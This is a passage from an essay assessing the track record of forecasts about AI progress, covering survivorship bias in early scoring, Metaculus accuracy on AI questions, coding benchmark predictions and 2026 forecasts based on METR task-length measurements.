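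Suppose forecasters predict when a hundred events will happen, with a median date ten years away for each, and their forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Perhaps twenty of the events happen in the first four years. Anyone who checks the record at that point will see only those twenty, all of which happened before the median date, because the other eighty questions haven't resolved yet.

Question 405 has the same problem. Before its median date of 16 November 2026, a count like Dillon's could include it only if it resolved early. A fairer method is to take a group of forecasts made at the same time, wait until all their median dates have passed, and count those that haven't come true as late. Those dates have now passed for the fifteen tasks to which researchers gave ten years in 2016.

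Scores that include questions about numbers as well as dates give a better picture of Metaculus forecasters. In 2023 the site scored 88 AI questions of these two kinds. The average score was 0.096, where lower is better, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over each question's range. The forecasts were clearly informative, although the date questions in the set still favour early answers.

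Other comparisons are less favorable. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research and forecasting, concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" in a tournament about AI progress. It also cautioned that some of the measures had little to do with AI, and that most of the forecasts were for dates before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI, which compared the forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. The forecasters beat the formula on AI questions too, but by only about 70% of their usual margin. This may be because AI is harder to predict, or because people write harder questions about it.

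Forecasts about coding benchmarks have also erred in both directions. Metaculus ran a group of questions on the best first-attempt score on the introductory APPS problems in each year from 2022 to 2025. In one year progress was slower than forecasters expected, with a median forecast of 11.9% and a best result of 7.08%. For another year, Metaculus recorded a median of 42.5% and a result of 54.5%. Both results were just inside the middle half of the forecast. Only six or seven people took part each time, so this is weak evidence.

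### Forecasts in 2026

Many people who forecast AI's progress on software now follow a measure from the research group METR. It estimates the length of the tasks an AI can complete about half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest figure METR reported in 2026 would be 24 hours. It had already reached about 12 hours by May, according to *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), and Cotra has since revised her software forecasts toward faster progress. Her earlier forecasts had not always been too cautious, since her predictions for 2025 were slightly too optimistic about benchmarks.

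One of Cotra's reasons is that few pieces of software seem to need a year of unbroken thought, and that most year-long projects look more like a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of almost any size.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar revision, but the claim in its title is limited to tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI can improve a program step by step if it can easily check each step. This approach works less well for software that depends on clever algorithms, or on many computers working at once, where small improvements may not lead to a good design.

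Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that most people he met at leading laboratories and around Silicon Valley now coded entirely through AI, and increasingly had it write the tests and check the code too. If his impression is right, a version of question 405 that required AI to write most of the code at a leading laboratory would also have resolved positively before the median date of November 2026.
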